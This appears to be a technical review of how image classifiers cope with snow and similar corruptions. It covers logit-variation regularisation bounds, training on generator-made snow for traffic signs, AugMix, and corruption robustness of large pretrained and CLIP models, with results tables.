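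The search for ALR adds to training time, but it is unclear by how much. In one table in the 2025 paper, ALR raises initial training time on CIFAR-10 from 8.4 to 11.2 hours. In another table, which lists identical accuracies, the time rises from 8.7 to 17.2 hours.

### Relatives: TRADES and adversarial logit pairing

ALR closely resembles TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that also compares each clean image with an altered one. TRADES compares the probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, while ALR compares the logits. The two penalties can differ because many sets of logits give nearly the same probabilities. Changing the logits from (2, 1) to (5, 4) leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the TRADES penalty is zero, while the ALR penalty is 4.24. Changing them from (10, 0) to (14, 0) makes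 an already confident answer slightly more confident, giving a KL divergence of about 0.0001 and an ALR distance of 4.

Penalising the distance between logits seems to add robustness that TRADES alone does not provide. In the 2022 experiments, Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with TRADES against ℓ2 changes, and its accuracy was 1.9% under StAdv and the source attack together. Adding VR raised this to 42.1% but lowered clean accuracy by seven points.

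Adversarial logit pairing is closer still to ALR. It finds the altered image with the highest classification loss and penalises the distance between its logits and those of the clean image. ALR ignores the label and finds the altered image whose logits are furthest from those of the clean image. In the bus example, both methods choose the image with logits (1.5, 1.2). If the other altered image had logits (2.8, 0.5) instead of (2.4, 0.7), ALR would choose that one, because its logits would be furthest away, at 0.94. Logit pairing would still choose the first image and penalise its distance of 0.54, because the network is more confident in "bus" on the second image, so its loss is lower.

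Stronger attacks broke adversarial logit pairing, so it is reasonable to ask whether VR and ALR merely make gradients less useful to an attacker. Dai and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence on regularised networks, and the results for VR are reassuring. The last attack, Square, uses no gradients and found no errors that the other three had missed. This check covers only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. The snow attack relies on PGD, and AutoAttack has no gradient-free counterpart to it.

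### The 2025 bound

The theorem behind ALR compares any two attacks, with sets C₁ and C₂, and doesn't require one to contain the other. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues explain it with a "radius" for each attack, the furthest distance that the attack can move an image's logits from their clean position, averaged over images. The gap between the losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of their radii, plus a small allowance for sampling. Theorem 3.1 in full assumes that L₁ is the larger of the two losses, and holds with probability at least 1 − p over n randomly drawn images:

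$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\le\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D,$$

$$D=M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}.$$

M₁ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The proof has four steps.

1. For each image, subtract the worst loss under C₂ from the worst loss under C₁. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, allows one to replace the expected difference by the average over n images and add D.
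2. The difference between the two losses is at most M₁ times the distance between the logits of the two worst versions.
3. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean logits.
4. The version with the worst loss need not be the one furthest from the clean image. Replacing each distance by the largest one that the attack allows can only raise the sum.

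With 10,000 images, a largest loss of 1 and p = 0.05, D is about 0.014. The difference between two losses can range from −M₂ to M₂, so Hoeffding's inequality strictly requires doubling D to about 0.027, which is still small.

The conditions on the loss are harder to meet, because it must have an upper limit and change gradually with the logits. Cross-entropy changes gradually but in general has no upper limit. Dai and colleagues reply that the quantity of interest is often the 0–1 loss, which is bounded because it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. But the 0–1 loss can jump when a tiny change in the logits changes the predicted label, so it violates the other condition. The theorem therefore applies to accuracy only indirectly, through a loss that meets both conditions, such as one that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the correct class gains a lead.

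It also assumes that the n images are independent of the network, as test images are. ALR reduces the distances on training images, so the benefit has to carry over to test images.

### Applying the theory to snow

The 2022 theorem does not cover the step from an ℓ2 ball to snow, because the snow set doesn't contain the ball. A ball of any size includes an image with one pixel slightly greener and another with every pixel slightly darker, and snow can produce neither. The snow attack of Kaufmann and colleagues can change only the flakes' brightness and, in the 2019 version, their direction, which gives it far less freedom than an attack that can change every colour value independently.

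One can repair this by taking the union of the ball and snow as the target, as the 2022 experiments did with StAdv and other attacks. The loss under snow alone can't exceed the loss under this union. But the bound then contains the variation over the union, including all the movement that snow causes in the logits. Limiting that variation by training on the ball would require an expansion function from the ball to snow, which Dai and colleagues did not measure.

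In a linear network, variation regularisation would also limit how far snow could move the logits. By Kireev and colleagues' measurements, the heaviest CIFAR-10-C snow typically moves an image about 24 times the usual ℓ2 radius. A linear network's logits could then move at most about 24 times as far under this snow as under the attack, so halving their movement under the attack would also halve this limit. Real networks are nonlinear, however, and the penalty acts only on images inside the ball. Even the lightest CIFAR-10-C snow moves an image almost six radii away, where the logits may behave quite differently.

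The 2025 bound does not require containment, so it applies to snow. But one of its two distances is measured under snow itself, and training on another attack may not reduce that distance. Suppose the distance is 0.54 under the source attack and 3.0 under snow. If ALR halves the source distance to 0.27 and leaves the snow distance unchanged, their sum falls by only 8%, from 3.54 to 3.27.

Even that improvement disappears under a sharper bound. The ℓ2 ball contains the clean picture, so the loss under the source attack is at least the clean loss. The loss gap between snow and the source attack is therefore no larger than the gap between snow and clean pictures, which is bounded by the snow distance alone. In the example, this sharper bound uses 3.0 both before and after regularisation. It does not include the source distance, which is all that ALR directly reduces here. Regularised training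 on an ℓ2 attack can improve the guarantee for snow only if it happens to reduce the snow distance as well.

The snow distance does not depend only on how much snow falls. In the 2019 attack, Kaufmann and colleagues observed that optimisation made the flakes fainter than in random snow but far more harmful.

Finally, both theorems limit the gap between two losses, not the loss itself. A network that gave every picture the same logits would have no variation and no gap under any attack, but it would be right only one time in ten on CIFAR-10. Less extremely, dividing all logits by ten cuts VR and ALR by 90% without changing the predicted label of any image, snowy or not. The classification loss discourages this, since it would rise from 0.31 to 0.64 for the clean bus, but with a large enough λ, some shrinking could still lower the total training loss.

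In practice, regularisation often lowers the losses as well as the gap. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ2-trained network on StAdv, the combined loss under both attacks rose without regularisation and fell with it. However, with many of the attacks that they used in initial training, adding regularisation lowered accuracy under the snow attack, which neither theorem rules out.

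## Training on learned models of snow

Variation regularisation offers little assurance about snow because the network trains only on small pixel changes. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) proposes training on snow itself, making it the source attack. A generator first learns from example pictures how snow changes a scene, and the classifier then trains on the generator's output. On traffic signs in heavy snow, this raises accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Part of that gain comes simply from having snowy pictures to learn from, and the benefit in rain is less consistent.

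### Learning to add snow

The generator is a function G(x, z) that takes a clear picture x and a short list of numbers z, the snow settings, and returns a snowy version of the picture. For some alterations, G has a known formula. Rotation needs only an angle, and ordinary adversarial training on pixels is the special case G(x, z) = x + z. Robey and colleagues saw no such formula for changing the weather in a street scene, so they learned G from two sets of pictures, one clear and one snowy. The pictures need no labels, and the two sets don't have to show the same signs.

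They used an existing image-translation method called MUNIT, which works roughly as follows.

1. An encoder splits each picture into its content, such as the shape of the sign, and a style, such as the weather.
2. A decoder learns to rebuild the picture from the two parts.
3. Another network learns to tell generated snowy pictures from the examples, and the generator learns to fool it.
4. After training, the decoder combines the content of a clear picture with a random style z, which gives a new snowy picture. Different values of z give different snow.

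Ideally, the generated pictures as a whole have the same distribution as the snowy examples. Even then, a generated picture may no longer show the sign it started from, so the method depends on a good generator. Robey and colleagues tested how much the generator's quality matters on photographs of house numbers, with contrast in place of snow. They saved the generator at eight points in its training, and classifiers trained with the later versions were more accurate. The version saved after ten training steps produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it was about as accurate as one trained without a generator.

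### Three ways to choose the snow

The training problem has the same form as adversarial training, with snow settings in place of pixel changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in Z}L\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),y\big)\Big].$$

Z is the range of settings that the trainer allows. Robey and colleagues let each number in z vary between −1 and 1, and used two numbers for very small pictures and eight for larger ones. Their three training methods differ in how hard they look for the worst z:

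- Random sampling (model-based data augmentation, MDA) draws z at random and doesn't search at all.
- Worst-of-k sampling (model-based robust training, MRT) draws k random settings and trains on those with the highest loss.
- Gradient search (model-based adversarial training, MAT) runs projected gradient descent on z, usually for ten steps.

All three also train on the clear picture and add the two losses together.

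A search over snow settings adjusts only a handful of numbers, each of which may whiten half the picture, whereas a pixel attack makes tiny changes to thousands of numbers. The snow search can produce only the kinds of snow that the generator has learned, while a pixel attack can produce patterns that no weather would cause. The pixel attack's one advantage is that a small enough ε keeps the sign recognisable. Limits on z keep it recognisable only if the generator preserves the sign throughout the allowed range.

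Worst-of-k sampling is a weak search for hard settings. In the pseudocode of Robey and colleagues, the trainer draws settings z for a whole batch of pictures, adds up the losses, and repeats this k times, keeping the draw with the highest total. If the loss on each picture varies independently with z and roughly follows a normal distribution, choosing the worst of ten settings for each picture separately would raise the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations. Choosing the worst of ten draws for a batch of 64 would raise it by only about 0.2, because hard and easy settings largely cancel out within a batch. This version should therefore behave much like random sampling.

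### Traffic signs at five levels of snow

Most tests of the method on snow use CURE-TSR, a dataset of 2.2 million pictures of 14 types of traffic sign. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) cropped the signs from videos, some filmed in Belgium and some made with a game engine. They added snow, rain and other conditions to the videos with Adobe After Effects, a visual effects program. Each condition has five levels, and level 0 is the clear picture. The test set has 3,334 filmed signs for every condition and level, from different videos than the training set.

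All the snow in CURE-TSR comes from one program. A generator trained on the snowy training images therefore learns the same artificial snow that appears in the test images. A high score shows only that the classifier is robust to that snow.

Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes an experiment with mild snow in training and heavier snow in the test. The generator learned from snow levels 0 and 1, and every classifier, including the two baselines, trained on labelled images from the same levels. All the classifiers had the same small architecture of two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers.

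| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 83.2 | 72.0 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 88.4 | 83.9 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
| One random z | 89.6 | 85.2 | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| Five random z | 90.2 | 85.3 | 75.8 | 68.5 |
| Worst of ten | 90.2 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| Gradient search | 89.4 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 58.3 |

At level 2, all six classifiers are within about two points of each other. At level 5, the three sampling methods lead the baselines by 12 to 16 points. Searching through ten batches gave exactly the same accuracy at level 5 as a single random draw.

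The thesis reports that by level 5 accuracy falls 20 to 25% for the model-based classifiers and nearly 40% for the baselines. These figures match the table if they are relative losses. The ordinary network loses 35 of its 88 points between levels 2 and 5, or 40%, and the sampling methods lose about 24%. But gradient search, which is also model-based, loses 35%, which is outside the reported range and close to the 37% lost by pixel-based adversarial training. The pixel attack in this experiment could change every colour value by 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit, so better-tuned pixel-based training might have been a stronger baseline.

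### A comparison with five seeds

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, January 2026) compared the three methods with ordinary training, pixel-based adversarial training and AugMix. Each method was used to train the same small type of network for 100 epochs on 19,610 clear signs, scaled to 32 × 32 pixels. Each result is an average over five runs with different random seeds. The pixel attack used ten steps and the usual limit of 8/255. Worst-of-k sampling used ten draws, gradient search used ten steps, and random sampling used one draw per picture.

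The table gives results at severity 5, with the generator also set to severity 5. The snow scores of the first two networks are approximate readings from a plot.

| Training | Snow accuracy | Snow calibration error | Rain accuracy | Rain calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55–65 | 30–32 | 57.9 | over 30 |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 55–65 | 30–32 | 54.0 | over 30 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 32 | 29.7 | 54.6 |
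| Random z | 76.1 | about 20 | 59.2 | 20–22 |
| Worst of ten | 76.2 | about 20 | 59.5 | 20–22 |
| Gradient search | 75.8 | about 20 | 62.8 | 20.6 |

In heavy snow, the three model-based methods are practically tied and at least ten points ahead of the rest. In mild snow there is little left to gain. At severity 2, pixel-based adversarial training already reached 96.6%, and the best model-based hybrid reached 97.2%. (The thesis networks scored only about 90% at this level, so accuracies from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.)

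In rain, random sampling was only 1.3 points better than ordinary training, though Martínez-Martínez and colleagues call this a clear gain. They also conclude that model-based training retains 75% accuracy under severe corruptions, which is true for snow but not for rain.

### Confidence in snow

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. Good calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n test pictures into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

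$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big|.$$

If a network is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Under that assumption, the network trained with random snow was about 96% confident in the heaviest snow and right 76% of the time, while the AugMix network was about 87% confident and right 55% of the time. Model-based training therefore seems to have improved calibration in snow by raising the network's accuracy, without lowering its confidence. The same holds in rain, where the gradient search and AugMix networks were both about 84% confident, but gradient search was right 63% of the time and AugMix 30%.

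A calibration error of 20 points is still large for a system that uses confidence to decide when to slow down or ask for help. In mild snow (severity 2), errors were about 4 points.

### How heavy the training snow should be

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also trained each method with the generator set to severity 2. As one would expect for snow, training at severity 5 gave two of the methods two to three points more accuracy in the heaviest snow, while training at severity 2 gave slightly better calibration in mild snow. For gradient search, the calibration error on severity 2 snow was 3.6% after training at severity 2 and 4.1% after training at severity 5.

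The results for rain were the opposite. Networks trained on milder rain did better in the heaviest rain, scoring 66.1% rather than 59.2% with random sampling and 70.2% rather than 62.8% with gradient search. The severity setting thus made a difference of about seven points, while choosing gradient search over random sampling made a difference of about four.

A possible reason is that a generator trained on heavy rain produces pictures in which the sign is no longer recognisable, and a classifier can learn little from those except to guess. According to Temel and colleagues, raindrops already cover much of the sign at level 1. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would require checking whether people can still read the generated signs.

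### AugMix and why it did badly here

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to make training pictures that prepare a classifier for corruptions the trainer doesn't know in advance.

1. Build three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of shades.
2. Apply each chain to the original and blend the three results with random weights.
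3. Blend that mixture with the original, again with a random weight.

The blending adds variety while keeping the picture fairly close to the original. AugMix makes two such versions of each picture, and its loss also penalises the network for answering differently on them:

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2).$$

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities for the original image and its two altered versions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is the average KL divergence of the three from their mean, and is zero when all three are identical.

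AugMix has worked well on other kinds of snow. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, it lowered a ResNet-50's snow CE on ImageNet-C from 86 to 75. But their baseline network did unusually badly on snow. The gain is only three points when measured from the snow CE of 78 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had published for the same architecture.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency penalty. They trained on the clear picture and the AugMix picture with the ordinary classification loss for each, as they did for the other methods. This makes the comparison more uniform, but the method is no longer quite AugMix. The change probably explains only a small part of the poor result. On CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and colleagues got an error rate of 13.1% by mixing without the penalty, compared with 11.2% for full AugMix and 26.9% for ordinary training. The penalty may matter more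 for calibration, which that experiment didn't cover. Full AugMix cut the average calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0% to 8.5%.

The choice of operations is probably a larger part of the explanation. To keep their test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that resembled an ImageNet-C corruption, including the ones closest to snow, which change brightness or contrast or blank out part of the picture. The generator in the 2026 comparison, by contrast, had the advantage of learning from the kind of snow used in the test.

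Missing operations would explain why AugMix failed to help, but not why it scored 28 points below ordinary training in rain. AugMix may be poorly suited to traffic signs. Hendrycks and colleagues mirror training pictures at random before mixing, which is harmless for a picture of a frog but turns a "no left turn" sign into "no right turn". Temel and colleagues found that adding flipped signs to the training set lowered accuracy by 6.78% on average. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues don't say whether they kept the mirroring. Their version of AugMix isn't useless in general, since it was at least as accurate as the model-based methods in their earlier study of brightness and contrast.

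AugMix also did badly in the 2020 paper, but that result is doubtful. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on ImageNet-C snow. The AugMix network got 1.1% right, less than the 2% expected from guessing. It is more likely that its training failed than that AugMix made it unusually sensitive to snow. In the same experiment, random sampling from a generator that had learned snow from ten other classes raised accuracy from 20.9% to 31.1%.

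### How much of the gain comes from seeing snow

In the 2026 comparison, the generator was trained on snowy images, but the baselines were not. The gap of 11 to 21 points between ordinary training and random sampling therefore reflects both the method and the extra data. Earlier experiments with different data help separate the two effects.

| Source of the generator's snow | Training pictures of the baselines | Better baseline | Best model-based result |
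|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-TSR, severity 5 (2026) | Clear | about 65 at most | 76.2 |
| CURE-TSR (2020) | Clear | 53.0 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet-C (2020) | Clear | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| CURE-TSR, level 1 (thesis) | Clear and level 1 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| CURE-TSR, level 2 (2020) | Clear and level 2 | 61.8 | 70.7 |

(Each row gives accuracy on CURE-TSR snow. The first row and the last two are for level 5.)

The last two rows show the fairest comparisons. In the thesis, all classifiers had the same labelled pictures, and the generator still added 12 points. In the 2020 experiment with level-2 snow, the baselines had an advantage because they trained on labelled snowy pictures, while the generator used unlabelled pictures at the same level. Worst-of-ten sampling was still nine points better, so access to snowy pictures can't explain the whole gain. The generator can put many snowfalls on every sign, whereas a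 baseline trains only on the combinations in the training set.

The gain also depends on which snow the generator learned from. On traffic signs, it was nine points with a generator that had learned from ImageNet-C snow and over 21 with one that had learned from CURE-TSR itself. More than half of the larger gain therefore depended on having examples of the snow used in the test. Someone who doesn't know what the snow will look like can expect a gain closer to nine points, or less if it resembles neither dataset's snow.

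Even in the fairest tests, using a generator helped mainly in snow heavier than any in training. With level-2 snow in training, worst-of-ten sampling beat the better baseline by only 1.5 points at level 3 and half a point at level 4. It is unclear whether a generator would help much if the baselines could train on labelled images of level-5 snow. The thesis acknowledges that such images would have improved every classifier and leaves that comparison to later work.

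Adding a few snowy pictures to the training set is not enough by itself. Temel and colleagues added 20 altered pictures of signs already in the set for each sign type and condition, including about 280 snowy pictures in total, and average accuracy over all conditions fell slightly. When they instead used a more varied set of computer-generated signs, accuracy in snow rose by 2.35% on average and by 4.34% for their small convolutional network.

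### Why random snow is nearly enough

Harmful pixel changes are too rare to turn up by chance, but harmful snow settings seem to be much more common. In the 2026 experiment, each picture got one random snow setting, z, in each of 100 epochs. If 5% of settings fooled the network, a given picture would have a 0.6% chance of never getting one of those settings. Searching for harmful settings adds little when random sampling already produces many of them.

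The results for snow fit this account. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared random sampling with gradient search at severity 5 using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different amounts of variation. Accuracy was 0.3 points higher with random sampling, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.9, so any advantage of gradient search in heavy snow is probably smaller than about 1.5 points.

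For rain, they compared the best version of each method, both trained at severity 2. Gradient search was 4.1 points better (interval 1.0 to 7.2, p = 0.016). This is fairly weak evidence, because they chose the versions by their test results and ran four such tests, for which a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. However, gradient search had a similar lead of 3.6 points with training at severity 5.

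In level 5 rain, the thesis found that gradient search reached only 63.3%, compared with 79.8 to 81.6% for the sampling methods and 80.4% for ordinary training. This is the opposite of what would be expected if position matters more for rain streaks than for snow. A streak across the diagonal bar of a "no parking" sign could cause a misclassification, while the same streak on the border might have no effect. Harmful settings would then be rarer, and a search would be more useful. An explanation based on rain alone can't account for both results.

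The thesis attributes the weakness of gradient search to its being local. It starts from the same point for every picture and may never reach distant kinds of weather, while random draws cover the whole range. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues in effect tested this idea with two hybrids, which start the gradient search from a random z or from the worst of ten random z's. If a poor starting point were the problem, the hybrids should have done better than plain gradient search. But they did about as well in mild and moderate rain, and in the heaviest rain the worst-of-ten hybrid was nearly three points worse.

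A strong search can also reduce accuracy. When Robey and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps on house numbers with changing brightness, accuracy fell from 81.9% with one step to 75.7% with ten. They suggest that more steps find more challenging variation. Some of those images may be challenging only because the generator has made the digit or sign unreadable, which raises the loss that the search maximises. How often this happens would depend on the generator and the allowed range of z, and differences in these could explain why gradient search did well in one study and badly in the other.

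### Cost

Once trained, all the classifiers take the same amount of computation to run, but the computation needed to train them differs widely. Random sampling runs the generator once per batch, and worst-of-ten sampling runs it ten times. Gradient search also runs it ten times and computes gradients through it at every step. In the 2026 measurements, ordinary training was fastest, followed by pixel-based adversarial training, random sampling, worst-of-ten sampling and gradient search. All three model-based methods also need a trained generator before they can start.

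Random sampling took longer than a ten-step pixel attack, although it needs no search. This is probably because one run of the generator, which is much larger than the four-layer classifier, takes longer than ten gradient steps through the classifier. With a large classifier, the pixel attack could take longer. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random sampling where computing time is limited and gradient search for severe corruptions. Their results support using gradient search for severe rain but not for the heaviest snow, where it took the most computing time and was no more accurate.

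## Large pretrained models and real snow

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on CIFAR, traffic signs or the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. Models pretrained on much larger datasets often lose less accuracy in rendered snow, though part of this gain comes from higher accuracy on all kinds of images. The available results suggest that adversarial fine-tuning of these models lowers their accuracy in snow. A study of street scenes found that models that do well in rendered snow also tend to do well in photographs of real snow, but that accuracy in rendered fog was a much poorer predictor of accuracy in real fog.

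### Robustness or just accuracy

A more accurate classifier usually makes fewer mistakes in snow too, so the useful comparison is with what its clean accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this idea into a number. They tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them ordinary networks, and fitted a curve β that predicts an ordinary network's accuracy on altered pictures from its clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a network f is its height above that curve:

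$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where acc₁ is clean accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy on the altered pictures. Relative robustness is simply the change in acc₂ that a training method brings about. A method can improve one and worsen the other, as some of their averages over synthetic corruptions show.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Average over corruptions |
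|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.4 | 32.4 |
| ShuffleNet (small version) | Ordinary | 60.6 | 23.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Ordinary | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | A billion Instagram photographs | 82.7 | 60.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9 | 65.6 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 beats ShuffleNet by nearly nine points on corrupted images, though its clean accuracy is only two points higher. Its effective robustness is therefore positive, but its relative robustness is −9.2 points.

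Pretraining on a billion Instagram photographs raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy on corrupted images by 11 points, but it seems to have improved the network generally without making it more robust than other networks with similar clean accuracy. Four ordinary networks with clean accuracies between 82.2 and 83.1% average 57 to 62% on the same corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix raised corrupted accuracy by 16 points without the extra photographs and with almost no change in clean accuracy.

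AdvProp also compares well with training on more data. The largest Instagram model, which had 85.4% clean accuracy, averaged 65.5% on the corruptions, while an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp and AutoAugment averaged 71.9%. AdvProp also performed best on weather corruptions in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kireev and colleagues.

### Architecture, size and pretraining data

Extra training data helps some networks far more than others. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared ResNets with vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into square patches and let each patch use information from all the others. Some networks trained only on ImageNet. Others trained first on ImageNet-21k, which is ten times larger, or on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million images, and then on ImageNet. Each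 cell gives accuracy on clean images, followed by average accuracy on ImageNet-C, including its four extra corruptions.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8 → 46.1 | 80.1 → 53.0 | 79.0 → 51.3 |
| ResNet-152, four times as wide | 80.4 → 54.5 | 84.8 → 65.3 | 87.3 → 73.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.9 → 52.2 | 84.0 → 65.8 | 84.1 → 67.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5 → 49.3 | 85.1 → 70.0 | 87.1 → 76.1 |

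When trained on ImageNet alone, the large transformer ViT-L/16 loses 27 points to the corruptions and does worse than the smaller ViT-B/16. When trained with JFT-300M, it loses only 11. ResNet-50 improves much less, from a loss of 31 points with ImageNet to 28 with JFT-300M, so a small network apparently can't make much use of 300 million images.

For the ResNets, some of the benefit again comes from higher clean accuracy. ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21k and the wide ResNet-152 with ImageNet have nearly the same clean accuracy, and their corrupted accuracies differ by only 1.5 points. The transformers do somewhat better on corrupted pictures than their clean accuracy suggests. After training on ImageNet-21k, ViT-L/16 beats the wide ResNet-152 by almost five points on corrupted pictures but only 0.3 on clean ones, with a third as many weights.

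Transformers are not always more robust than convolutional networks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 models and reported 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better. Among networks with ordinary ImageNet training, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, scored 53.2 and the transformer Swin-B scored 45.6, though their clean accuracies were within half a point of each other. Liu and colleagues credit features that ConvNeXt shares with transformers, such as cutting the input into patches, rather than the exchange of information between patches.

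Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also produced large gains. Swin-B rose from 45.6 to 56.4 while its clean accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, which looks like a real gain in robustness. ViT-B rose from 34.3 to 57.5, but much of that gain may have little to do with the additional images. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet photographs with MAE, a method that trains the model to fill in hidden patches, reached 49.4, which accounts for 15 of the 23 points.

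### Accuracy in snow

Averages over many corruptions can hide how classifiers perform on snow, as they did for adversarial training. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) gives separate results for ImageNet-C snow. These scores are best compared only with each other, since other studies may use snow of a different severity.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in snow | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
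| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 44.3 | 35.8 |
| ViT-B | 76.8 | 45.7 | 31.1 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 57.6 | 25.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.5 | 65.4 | 20.1 |
| DeiT | 84.6 | 69.0 | 15.6 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 67.2 | 17.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 30.4 |
| MAE | 67.6 | 25.9 | 41.7 |
| CLIP | 68.3 | 38.2 | 30.1 |
| SynCLR | 80.5 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| SynCLIP | 55.1 | 16.6 | 38.5 |

DeiT has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe, and it loses half as many points of accuracy in snow. Its accuracy on clean pictures is also eight points higher, but ConvNeXt is even more accurate on clean pictures and does worse than DeiT in snow. The training recipe therefore seems to matter at least as much as the architecture.

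CLIP learned to match hundreds of millions of web pictures with their captions, and can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. Snow lowers its accuracy by as many points as it lowers ViT-B's, and CLIP is less accurate to begin with. Training on a huge collection of pictures is evidently not enough by itself to make a classifier robust to snow.

MAE's result looks much worse here than in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Its clean accuracy is 67.6%, compared with 83.6% in theirs, which suggests that this evaluation trained a simple classifier on frozen MAE features, whereas Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. If so, the pretrained features are not robust on their own, and much of the robustness in their benchmark comes from fine-tuning.

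SynCLR and SynCLIP were trained on computer-generated pictures. SynCLR is almost four points more accurate than MoCo v3 on clean pictures but six points less accurate in snow. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* attributes such gaps to the blur, noise and bad weather in collections of real photographs. This explanation is plausible, but generated pictures differ from photographs in other ways.

None of this protects a model against snow chosen by an adversary. DINOv2 is among the best models in the table, but a large version did badly against Kaufmann and colleagues' snow attack. The table predates DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP 2, the successor to CLIP's close relative SigLIP.

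Newer vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, seem fairly robust to snow. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) lists the five most harmful corruptions for each model on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about charts, diagrams and photographs. For Gemma 3 12B and two InternVL 3.5 models, snow is not on the list at any severity. The fifth corruption on these lists lowered scores by 5.6 to 6.5 points, so even the heaviest snow lowered them by at most that much, while zoom blur lowered them by 9.9 to 12.3. For two other models, light snow is on the list but lowered scores by only 1.2 and 1.5 points.

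Snow may matter more when the task is to recognise objects. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common corruptions but less robust to some others, including snow. It tested them on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Models may be able to answer some MMMU-Pro questions from the text or a few large shapes, so those questions are a weaker test of what a model can still recognise.

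### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Adversarial training lowered corruption scores for most large networks, as it did for ResNets. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 lowered ConvNeXt-B's score from 53.2 to 38.8 and Swin-B's from 45.6 to 39.3. ViT-B's score rose slightly, from 34.3 to 36.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacked images added variety to the training data, which ViTs particularly need. But the smaller ViT-S's score fell from 32.0 to 27.8, so only ViT-B supports this explanation. The adversarially trained ViT-B is still 21 points behind the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

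CLIP has its own form of adversarial fine-tuning, called FARE. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to give attacked pictures the features that the frozen copy gives clean ones. For each picture x, the penalty is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where φ_θ₀ is the frozen copy and φ_θ the one in training. This resembles adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), but FARE's target is fixed, so the network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking its outputs.

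Fine-tuning can still move the features of clean pictures away from their original values. *LORE* (2025) limits this shift to a set fraction of the features' length, and a small extra network adjusts the weight of the limit for each picture. The scores below are for a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet.

| Fine-tuning | Attack in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
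| None | None | 59.8 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 1/255 | 56.6 | 8.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 52.9 | 19.3 |
| LORE | 2/255 | 55.7 | 24.0 |
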